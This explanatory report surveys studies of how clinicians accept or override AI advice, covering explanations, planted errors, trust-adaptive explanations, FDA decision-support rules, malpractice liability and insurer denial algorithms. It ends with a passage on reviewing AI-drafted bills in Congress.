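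Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a best choice (1 point), a fair one (0.5) or the worst (0). Clinicians scored 0.357 on average without advice. The table gives their scores with advice.

| Explanation | Score with a right recommendation | Score with a wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo: the advice is "based on patients' ICD-9 codes" (standard codes for diagnoses) | 0.357 | 0.311 |
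| Feature attribution: four facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong recommendations lowered scores overall, most of all when they came with a feature attribution. Among the separate explanations, only feature attribution led to scores significantly below what clinicians achieved alone. Clinicians seemed to do better with prescribing rules, perhaps because they could check whether the recommended drug fit the rule for that patient, but the difference between the two kinds of explanation could be due to chance.

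One of the wrong recommendations was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, although published guidelines make it a poor choice for such patients. A feature attribution, which lists the facts that favoured a recommendation, could accurately include the failure of an earlier drug, making a switch to venlafaxine look sensible. It would not include the reason against venlafaxine, which the clinician needs.

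The clinicians also made little use of good advice. Correct recommendations raised their average score only to 0.384, which was not a significant gain. Always taking the AI's first choice would have scored 0.667. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those not familiar with it at all. Clinicians who were more familiar with it also tended to be more confident and score lower.

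*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested an AI with a consistent bias. According to The Hospitalist, hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states judged whether patients with acute breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways. A randomly chosen 226 saw the AI's predictions with explanations, and 231 saw the predictions without them.

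A standard AI with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points compared with working unaided. A systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce the harm. In *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, Bihorac (2026) describes how the explanations marked the areas of the chest X-ray that the model had used. To catch a biased prediction from these marks, a clinician has to work out, while also reading the X-ray, that a model using those areas cannot be measuring the disease it predicts.

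Visual explanations may add little even when the AI is mostly right. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a picture of what had influenced the AI. The second gain was not significant.

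### Planted errors in language models' advice

Language models' explanations are written in fluent medical prose, which could make errors easier to check or easier to believe. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

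The trial's registration, copied by MedPath, describes the errors as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors. In an example from Bihorac, a 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened during the day. Antibodies in her blood pointed to myasthenia gravis, a treatable disorder in which nerves fail to signal properly to muscles. The advice suggested ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells, and cited a test of her muscles' electrical activity, although the doctors had received no results from such a test.

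Doctors given correct AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with deliberate errors scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. If the errors lowered first-choice accuracy only in the three cases that contained them, they lowered it there by almost 30 percentage points. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some never read the errors.

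Everyone in the trial had the training and could consult the AI, so the trial can't show whether the training helped or whether flawed advice was worse than none. A doctor could have caught the invented muscle test, but only by looking for the result in the file. That still makes the AI's explanation easier to check than a coloured patch on an X-ray, though it protects the patient only if the doctor checks it.

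#### Warning doctors about particular cases

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to prompt such checks in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Another 72 doctors with AI training judged six cases, this time with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained planted errors in three of them. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. Each accuracy rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families.

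Doctors given these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Such ratings can mislead, as the AI's own confidence did in Cau and Spano's loan experiment. Qazi and colleagues, however, took their ratings from other models, whose assessments could differ from ChatGPT's.

The researchers planted the errors by hand, so the other models were unlikely to make the same ones. In real use, language models may make the same mistakes because they are trained on much of the same text. The traffic light would then be green even though the advice was wrong. Doctors in this trial received the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

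#### Three ways to present a diagnosis

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues used a language model's own mistakes. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a short answer, as a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or as step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis. The table gives ranges because some explanations were themselves right and others wrong.

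| Format | GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | Radiologists followed a right diagnosis | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its short answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped doctors judge when GPT-4 was wrong.

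The table supports only part of that conclusion. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the short answer. They did better with step-by-step reasoning because they accepted more of the right diagnoses and because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned that way. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted statistically for GPT-4's accuracy. It disappeared when they kept only cases in which the advice was equally right or wrong in every format, though the format could make the least difference in these cases.

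The list of five did badly, so showing alternatives may not prevent over-reliance. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. They did not test Miller's proposal, an unranked list with evidence for and against each option.

GPT-4 alone was still more accurate than any of the groups. Radiologists with step-by-step reasoning rejected 70% of its wrong diagnoses and fewer than a tenth of its right ones, which would have been enough to beat GPT-4 in a yes-or-no task. But here they also had to supply the right diagnosis, and judging by the figures, they did so in at most about half of the cases where they rejected a wrong one.

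#### Doubting advice and accepting it anyway

Doctors may sense that AI advice is wrong and still accept it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine doctors 21 cases each, with advice that was wrong in 11 of them. Participants learned after each case whether the advice had been right. They trusted wrong advice about 0.8 points less than right advice on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half the wrong advice. They rejected 16% of the right advice.

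The doctors made the right decision 66% of the time, compared with 48% for the AI. If the AI had been right 95% of the time and the doctors had accepted its correct and incorrect advice at the same rates, they would have been right 82% of the time. These figures are approximate because the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections.

Doctors do not seem especially wary of advice from an AI. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), a news report from October, describes a randomised study of doctors who teach internal medicine in hospitals. They rated AI-written consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed the advice came from. Similar adoption rates are reasonable if the two kinds of advice are equally good, but they do not show whether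 the doctors could pick out bad advice from either source.

### Refusing advice that was right

In most of these experiments, researchers made the AI wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, studied an AI that was usually right. Thirteen ear specialists and trainees at a hospital in Seoul diagnosed 100 images of the eardrum, then did so again three months later with the AI's answers beside the images but no explanation or confidence score. The AI gave the correct main diagnosis (a long-standing infection with a perforated eardrum, fluid in the middle ear, or neither) for 95% of the images.

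| | Professors | Senior trainees | Junior trainees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 79% | 65% | 54% |
| Accuracy with the AI | 90% | 94% | 87% |
| Accepted the AI's answer when their own had differed | 66% | 84% | 80% |
| Right after accepting | 96% | 97% | 95% |
| Right after refusing | 42% | 47% | 17% |

The clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's answer in 499 of 1,300 readings. They accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these and were right 96% of the time. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right 32% of the time.

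These two percentages make the clinicians' judgement look worse than it was. Based on the published counts, the AI was right in about 445 of the 499 disagreements (89%), so accepting its answer usually looked wise. If clinicians had refused at random, they would have been right in at most 11% of their refusals. They were right in 32%, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent.

When the doctors disagreed with the AI, they rejected about 70% of its wrong answers and 15% of its right ones. This made them nearly five times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, but they needed to be about eight times as likely to break even. Their final diagnoses were right in 83% of these cases, compared with 89% if they had always accepted the AI's answer. The professors knew the most, but they rejected the AI's answers twice as often as the senior trainees did, with no more success.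 With the AI's help, the senior trainees went from being less accurate than the professors to more accurate.

The comparison somewhat favours the AI. Yi and colleagues used only images on which two experts had agreed, which probably removed the hard cases where a professor's judgement helps most. All the clinicians worked alone first, so memory or practice may account for some of their improvement. The clinicians' opinions also changed over the three months. In 33 readings, a clinician who had initially been right and agreed with the AI switched to a wrong answer that the AI did not support. Some apparent refusals to follow the AI may likewise be changes of mind that had little to do with it.

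The clinicians took a median of three seconds per image, with or without the AI. At that speed, an explanation that takes a minute to read would be of no use. A confidence score might help, particularly if it flagged the few images on which the AI was likely to be wrong. Yi and colleagues did not test one, but they raise the question of whether it would help in borderline cases.

Doctors may also defer to an AI for reasons other than accuracy, such as liability if they reject advice that proves right. Patients may also notice a disagreement. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes an experiment in which 135 adults had an online therapy session with a chatbot playing a human doctor. When an AI consulted for a second opinion disagreed with the "doctor", participants saw the doctor as lazier and the medical judgement as less certain. A doctor who overrides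 an AI in front of a patient therefore needs a reason the patient can understand.

### Fitting the explanation to the doctor's trust

The psychiatrists ignored good advice, while the doctors in Pakistan accepted bad advice. An explanation that corrects one of these mistakes could worsen the other. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) therefore varied the explanation based on how much the person trusted the AI at that moment.

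In a set of experiments, doctors diagnosed 30 imaginary patients from a list of symptoms, choosing among four conditions. They decided alone, saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence, and decided again. Then they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was right 71% of the time, and doctors alone were right 74% of the time. The AI's confidence was well calibrated, so when it reported 80% confidence, it was right about 80% of the time.

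When doctors disagreed with the AI, whether they accepted its diagnosis depended heavily on how much they trusted it. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. As in He and colleagues' loan study, deciding before seeing the AI's advice did not prevent either mistake.

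Srinivasan and Thomason had GPT-4o write two kinds of explanation. If a doctor's trust was 4 or less, the system showed a few sentences supporting the AI's diagnosis. If it was above 8, the system showed reasons the diagnosis might be wrong, such as another condition that would fit the symptoms. At trust levels in between, doctors saw only the AI's diagnosis and confidence. The researchers ran the same tests on lay people who answered science questions.

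Across these groups, supporting explanations reduced rejections of correct advice by 13% to 31% when trust was low, and raised the accuracy of final decisions by 10% to 19%. Reasons to doubt the advice reduced acceptance of incorrect advice by 10% to 23% when trust was high, and raised accuracy by 8% to 20%. Using both in the same session worked better than using either alone. Doctors' accuracy fell when the system showed supporting explanations in every case, regardless of trust.

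This may be partly why many experiments find that explanations make no difference on average. The same explanation can persuade a sceptic to reconsider and give someone who already trusts the AI another reason not to check its advice. If an experiment includes both kinds of participant, the effects can cancel out.

GPT-4o wrote paragraphs for or against whichever diagnosis the AI had given, right or wrong, so doctors with high trust saw reasons to doubt good advice as well as bad. The paragraphs could improve decisions only by making doctors look at the symptoms again. A pause had a similar effect on lay people, who relied less on wrong advice when they had to wait ten seconds before accepting it. A message that the AI was "thinking" did not help those with low trust, presumably because it gave them no new reason to reconsider.

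The method would be hard to use on a ward. It relied on doctors reporting their trust after every case, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not estimate trust accurately from behaviour alone. The study had only 20 doctors in each group, and they learned the right diagnosis immediately. On a ward, the diagnosis may take days or never become certain. A hospital could instead compare each doctor's past decisions to accept or refuse AI advice with the diagnoses that later tests confirmed. This would show whether a doctor tends to accept or refuse too much, even when the doctor's stated trust doesn't match their behaviour.

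## Medical rules and malpractice when a doctor accepts or overrides

The doctors in these experiments risked nothing by accepting bad advice or refusing good advice. In a hospital, either mistake may harm the patient, who may then sue. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some AI software before doctors use it, and a jury may later decide whether a doctor was negligent to accept or override its advice.

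### When software escapes device regulation

The FDA treats software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, so a developer may need the FDA's permission before selling such software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that advises health professionals if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the agency's current interpretation of those criteria. The agency issued it on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month. The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the Act in other ways.

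Under the first criterion, the software must not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or patterns from monitoring devices. The FDA counts repeated measurements as a pattern, so software may use a single blood glucose result but not the readings of a continuous glucose monitor. An AI that analyses chest X-rays or images of the eardrum is a device even if it explains its recommendations well.

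The second criterion limits the software to medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results, clinical guidelines and published studies. According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the guidance, well-understood and accepted sources must support the information's relevance to the patient's care.

Under the third criterion, the software must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. Software that advises patients is a device. The FDA adds that exempt software must not replace or direct the professional's judgement, so it normally expects a list of options instead of a specific instruction. But it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, such software could recommend one antibiotic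 based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The guidance gives examples but no test for deciding when only one option is appropriate.

The fourth criterion requires the software to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language who the software is for, what inputs it needs, how the algorithm works, what data they built it on and how it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and flag any that are missing or unexpected. The most useful facts should come first, to avoid overloading the reader.

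The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet this criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device. An AI that recommends vasopressor doses in intensive care would probably be one too, even if it explained its recommendations very well. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the earlier January version, notes that the FDA had still not explained which decisions are time-critical. The examples in the current version clarify this a little. Software that predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack or similar event may escape enforcement, but not if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

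### Two products under the rule

Suppose two products advise doctors on blood thinners for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. The patient is a 68-year-old man whose record lists high blood pressure. A widely used scale gives him one point for his age and one for his blood pressure, and American guidelines recommend a blood thinner for men with two points or more.

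| | Guideline product | Score product |
|---|---|---|
| What the doctor sees | The guideline and its date; the two facts and their points; several suitable drugs; a note that a kidney test is missing | "Treatment score: 83 out of 100" |
| No images, signals or patterns | Meets it, by taking the diagnosis from the record | Meets it, if it uses the same record |
| Medical information only | Meets it | Meets it, if every input has an accepted link to strokes |
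| Supports the doctor's judgement | Meets it, by listing options | Unclear, since a doctor may read 83 as an instruction |
| Basis open to review | Probably meets it, if the developer also describes its testing | Fails |

The developer could describe the product's algorithm and studies in a manual, but the doctor still wouldn't know which facts produced this man's score of 83.

Suppose the entry for high blood pressure came from one reading in an emergency department, and every later reading was normal. A doctor using the guideline product can see that the entry supplied one of the two points, check it and remove it. The patient then has one point, and the guidelines leave more to the doctor's judgement. A doctor using the score product has no reason to look at that entry. The criterion therefore favours explanations that a doctor can check.

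The score product is still allowed, but it becomes a device, and the FDA may demand evidence that it works. The guideline product can reach hospitals without that review, which leaves each doctor to catch its mistakes. This is reasonable only if doctors do catch them. The FDA suggests that developers may need usability testing "in some cases", but does not ask them to show that doctors override wrong recommendations more often than right ones.

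A language model could also cite a guideline that had played no part in its recommendation, and a doctor might not be able to tell. Such a citation would not satisfy the rule, since the Act refers to the basis for the recommendation and the FDA wants doctors to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient.

### What mock juries decide

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported in November that doctors who disagree with AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. The article draws on a study that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in invented cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The researchers randomly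 varied what jurors learned about the AI.

| What jurors learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | 72.9% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time. In a second case, about a missed lung cancer, 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Bettelheim adds that fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate.

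These jurors considered only overrides that had gone badly, as real jurors do. A radiologist who dismisses a false alarm harms nobody, so that decision doesn't lead to a lawsuit.

Two experiments on treatment found a similar penalty. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) surveyed 2,000 American adults about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high, and her doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed her. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor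 could have made the decision.

| Who judged | Standard dose, as the AI advised | Standard dose, against the AI's advice | High dose, as the AI advised | High dose, against the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US public, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German public, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | About 6.1 | 5.31 |

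Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the effect of the AI's advice from the effect of the treatment. In 2020, Americans rated a doctor 1.22 points lower for going against the AI, whichever dose the doctor gave. Giving the high dose lowered the rating by only 0.68 points. By 2023 the penalty for going against the AI had fallen to 0.42 points, about a third of its earlier size. The pattern did recur, though, and Tacconelli and colleagues describe their result as a replication. The two studies recruited participants through different companies, which may explain some of the change.

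When the AI recommended the high dose, Americans in 2023 judged accepting and rejecting the advice about equally reasonable. Accepting was clearly safer for the doctor when the AI recommended the standard dose. These results give little support to legal scholars' earlier fear that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice.

All these participants read short descriptions, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and deliberate together. The chemotherapy results also rest on a single scenario. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, but Tobia and colleagues note that what a jury would probably decide still influences the settlement.

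### The incentive to accept doubtful advice

Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, use a simple model to show how liability could affect a doctor's choice. A doctor who rejects correct advice bears the full legal cost, L. A doctor who accepts wrong advice may share the blame with the manufacturer and bears only a fraction of the cost, s. If p is the chance that the advice is right, then

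expected cost of accepting = (1 − p) × s × L

expected cost of overriding = p × L

Suppose a doctor thinks a recommended dose has a 40% chance of being right, L is 100 and s is one half. The expected cost is 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30 for accepting and 0.4 × 100 = 40 for overriding. If both mistakes would harm the patient equally, overriding is better for the patient, but accepting is legally safer for the doctor. With these values of L and s, this conflict arises whenever the doctor thinks the chance that the dose is right is between a third and a half.

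A good reason for the override could remove this conflict. If it halved the blame for a mistaken override, the expected cost of overriding would fall from 40 to 20, and the doctor would be safer doing what seemed best for the patient. An explanation from the AI can also help by making it riskier to accept a bad recommendation. If the screen shows that a dose is based on an outdated blood pressure reading, a doctor who accepts it can't easily blame the manufacturer, so s rises.

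The model treats all overrides alike, but for a radiologist the consequences depend on whether the AI raised an alarm. Accepting a false alarm usually leads to extra tests, while dismissing a true alarm can lead to a lawsuit like the one in Bernstein's experiment. If the AI finds nothing, a radiologist who is still suspicious and orders another scan runs little legal risk. Radiologists therefore face pressure to follow the AI's alarms, but not its advice in general. Bernstein worries that this will produce more defensive medicine, meaning tests and treatments that doctors order mainly to protect themselves.

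#### What a doctor can record

None of these mock-jury experiments tested whether a written reason protects a doctor. The closest evidence comes from a later study by Bernstein's group, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. Its 282 participants judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. 74.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it alone first and again with the AI. The error was the same in both cases, but in the second, participants could see that the radiologist had formed an independent opinion. AJMC (2026) notes that it is unknown whether reading twice would also help when the AI misses something.

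A review from October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*, recommends that doctors record their reasons for accepting or rejecting a recommendation, other than the fact that the system made it. It cites a report that England's National Health Service now faces its first negligence claims in which AI may have played a role. For the man with atrial fibrillation, a doctor could justify an override by noting that the diagnosis of high blood pressure rested on one emergency reading and listing the dates of the later normal ones. That would be a much stronger reason than "clinical judgement".

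Records also carry risks for doctors, because if the software logs every recommendation, a patient's lawyer may be able to find each one the doctor rejected. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025), ten physicians discussed an imaginary AI that recommended drug doses. They regarded their own judgement as the best protection for themselves and their patients, but worried that doctors in a busy hospital would default to the AI's answer. They were also unsure how their usual ways of reducing legal risk, including documentation, would need to change.

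Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025), in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, argue that explanations should address such concerns. They distinguish information about the law, such as who is liable for a hospital's own AI, from information that could become evidence, such as a doctor's notes. Bernstein's results suggest that the AI's error rate could be useful evidence. If a screen shows that 80 of every 100 scans the AI flags contain no bleeding, the radiologist knows how much weight to give a flag. If the radiologist dismisses it and is wrong, a jury can use the same figure to understand why.

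### Liability as protection for patients

Doctors may sometimes deserve the penalty for overriding AI. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that, as some AI tools become highly accurate or standard, doctors could be negligent for not using them when they would have prevented a mistake. In the study of ear diseases, clinicians were right only about a third of the time when they rejected the AI's answer. Fear of a lawsuit might have prevented some of these bad overrides, and it might also lead hospitals to investigate doctors who routinely ignore good advice.

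This argument is convincing when a doctor dismisses accurate advice without checking anything. It is weaker when the doctor examined the patient, found a specific fault in the recommendation and was unlucky. Penalising both doctors equally would discourage the overrides that patients need. The double-reading result suggests that jurors can consider how careful a doctor was if they have evidence of it. Tobia and colleagues add that a doctor who is very confident that advice will harm a patient should reject it despite the legal incentive to accept it.

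The American Medical Association wants to change the incentive by law. *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the association asked for new state and federal laws under which doctors would not be liable for harm that AI products cause. The association also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

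Disclosure would help doctors and jurors, but the shield could backfire. If it protected doctors who accepted wrong advice but not those who rejected correct advice, s would fall to zero in Wei and colleagues' model, and accepting would always be legally safer. The shield would also need to cover careful overrides.

### When an insurer's clinician signs the denial

American health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before agreeing to pay for it. An algorithm may recommend a denial, which a doctor employed by the insurer then signs. The patient's own doctor can recommend the treatment but cannot overrule the insurer. Mansi and colleagues assert that insurers already use opaque algorithms to deny necessary care. Public evidence supports parts of that claim, but much of the rest is still an allegation.

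In 2023, ProPublica reported, based on internal documents, that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged requests in which the test did not match the diagnosis, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. Cigna replied that the software was a simple sorting tool rather than AI, that it covered mostly low-cost tests, and that the reviews came after treatment and so did not deny anyone care.

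The news site STAT reported the same year on nH Predict, an algorithm that a UnitedHealth subsidiary used to estimate how long older patients would need rehabilitation after leaving hospital. Managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. A US Senate subcommittee found in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for such care had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, though this does not prove the algorithm caused the increase.

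In a lawsuit filed in 2023, patients' families allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal denials, and that more than 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. If so, 10,000 denials would lead to about 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals. That would be troubling, but we couldn't infer from it how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. UnitedHealth replies that it uses nH Predict as a guide to the care a patient may need, and bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and bad faith to proceed.

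California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, prohibits an insurer's AI tool from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other health professional competent in the clinical issues may make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The tool must use information about the individual patient, not just data about groups, and regulators may inspect it.

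Other states have written similar rules. Texas bars automated systems from making adverse decisions, even in part. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to use independent judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. State laws like these generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare in which UnitedHealth used nH Predict. Federal rules require Medicare Advantage plans to base decisions on the individual patient and to have a suitable professional review medical denials.

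SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review and does not require the insurer to show its reviewer why the algorithm recommended denial. To test whether reviewers make the decisions themselves, a regulator could have an insurer send them a random sample of files without the algorithm's recommendation. If reviewers approved 30% of the requests the algorithm would deny when they couldn't see its recommendation, but only 2% when they could, their review would be adding very little.

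## AI-drafted bills in Congress and other parliaments

In the US House of Representatives, members' staff and outside groups now send bills written with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to the Office of the Legislative Counsel, a nonpartisan group of attorneys who turn members' policies into statutory text. These attorneys do most of the work of reviewing AI-drafted bills in the House. An insurer's reviewer can check a denial against one patient's records, but a lawyer reviewing an AI-drafted bill has to check it against every existing law it would change and against what a legislator wants it to achieve.

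### The lawyers who check the drafts

In *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, Burke (2025) told a House subcommittee that his office prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments in the 118th Congress, which sat in 2023 and 2024. It prepared nearly three bills for each of the 10,564 that members introduced. The office had 68 attorneys in 2024, so each handled roughly 380 bills and amendments a year. In the first 60 days of the next Congress, requests for legislation were 72% higher than in the same period two years earlier, though Burke did not attribute the increase to AI.

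Between 2018 and April 2025, the office grew from 47 attorneys to 73, while their average experience fell from 15.5 years to 12.1. New recruits lowered the average, but the office also lost some of its most experienced people. By Burke's percentages, about nine attorneys had served for 30 years or more in 2018, and about seven in 2025. The attorneys who know an area of law best also have to train the newcomers in it, which leaves them less time to draft.

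Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, reports that the office had 78 attorneys by March 2026, when Burke testified again, and that 58% of them had served less than ten years. The article also summarises an August 2026 investigation by Owen Dahlkamp of Politico, who interviewed eight officials with past or present ties to the office. Someone who had advised the office on AI told Dahlkamp that its lawyers spend longer fixing AI-drafted bills than they would writing them from scratch.

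That is an anonymous adviser's judgement, not a timed comparison, but it is easy to see how it could be true. Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to draft a bill from scratch and four hours to check an AI draft, and has to start again if the draft is unusable. If 30% of AI drafts are usable, the average bill takes 4 + 0.7 × 10 = 11 hours. If 60% are usable, it takes eight. AI drafts save the lawyer time only if

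time to check a draft < share of drafts that are usable × time to draft from scratch

The staffer who sends the draft doesn't spend those four hours, and so may keep sending AI drafts even if the House loses more time on them than it saves.

Some drafts may avoid legal review altogether. By April 2025 the office had created a "formatting only" track for clients who have their own text and don't want a lawyer to review it. Burke reasoned that bills serve various legitimate goals and not all of them need a full review. But an AI-drafted bill that takes this route will look as professional as one a lawyer has checked.

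### One wrong paragraph number

Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* (2026) reports that, according to Dahlkamp's sources, chatbots cite earlier statutes incorrectly and sometimes define "state" as only the 50 states, which would exclude the District of Columbia and tribal nations from a federal programme.

An invented example shows how a wrong citation could get past a reader. Section 4(b) of a Rural Clinics Act limits two kinds of yearly grant. Paragraph (1) limits grants for equipment to $50,000, and paragraph (2) limits grants for staff to $50,000. A member of Congress wants to raise the limit for staff to $80,000, and a chatbot drafts this:

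> Section 4(b)(1) of the Rural Clinics Act is amended by striking "$50,000" and inserting "$80,000".

The chatbot's draft was meant to raise the Act's limit for staff, but it raises the limit for equipment instead. The chatbot relied on a 2022 copy of the Act, in which the limit for staff was in paragraph (1). Congress added the limit for equipment in 2024 and renumbered the paragraphs, so paragraph (1) now contains the limit for equipment.

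The office already uses software, the Comparative Print Suite, that shows how a bill would change current law. Engadget reports that it returns an error if it can't determine where a change belongs. It would therefore flag a reference to section 4(b)(3), which doesn't exist. But it would make the change to paragraph (1) without a warning, because that paragraph exists and contains the figure "$50,000".

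Three pieces of information would help a lawyer notice the mistake.

| What comes with the draft | What it would contain here | What the lawyer could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| The source of the provision | Section 4(b), as it stood in 2022 | The copy is older than the 2024 amendment, so the numbering may have changed |
| The existing law with the change marked | (1) equipment: $80,000, previously $50,000; (2) staff: $50,000 | The bill raises the limit for equipment |
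| The policy choice | Clinics should be able to receive up to $80,000 a year for staff | The member wanted to raise the limit for staff |

A lawyer who reads the marked-up law alongside the policy statement can see the mismatch in seconds. Neither document would be enough by itself, because raising the limit for equipment is a sensible thing for a bill to do, and the policy statement matches what the member asked for.

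The member's office has to write the policy statement. If the chatbot wrote it from its own draft, it would probably state that the bill raises the limit for equipment, and the mismatch would disappear.

#### Choices nobody knew they were making

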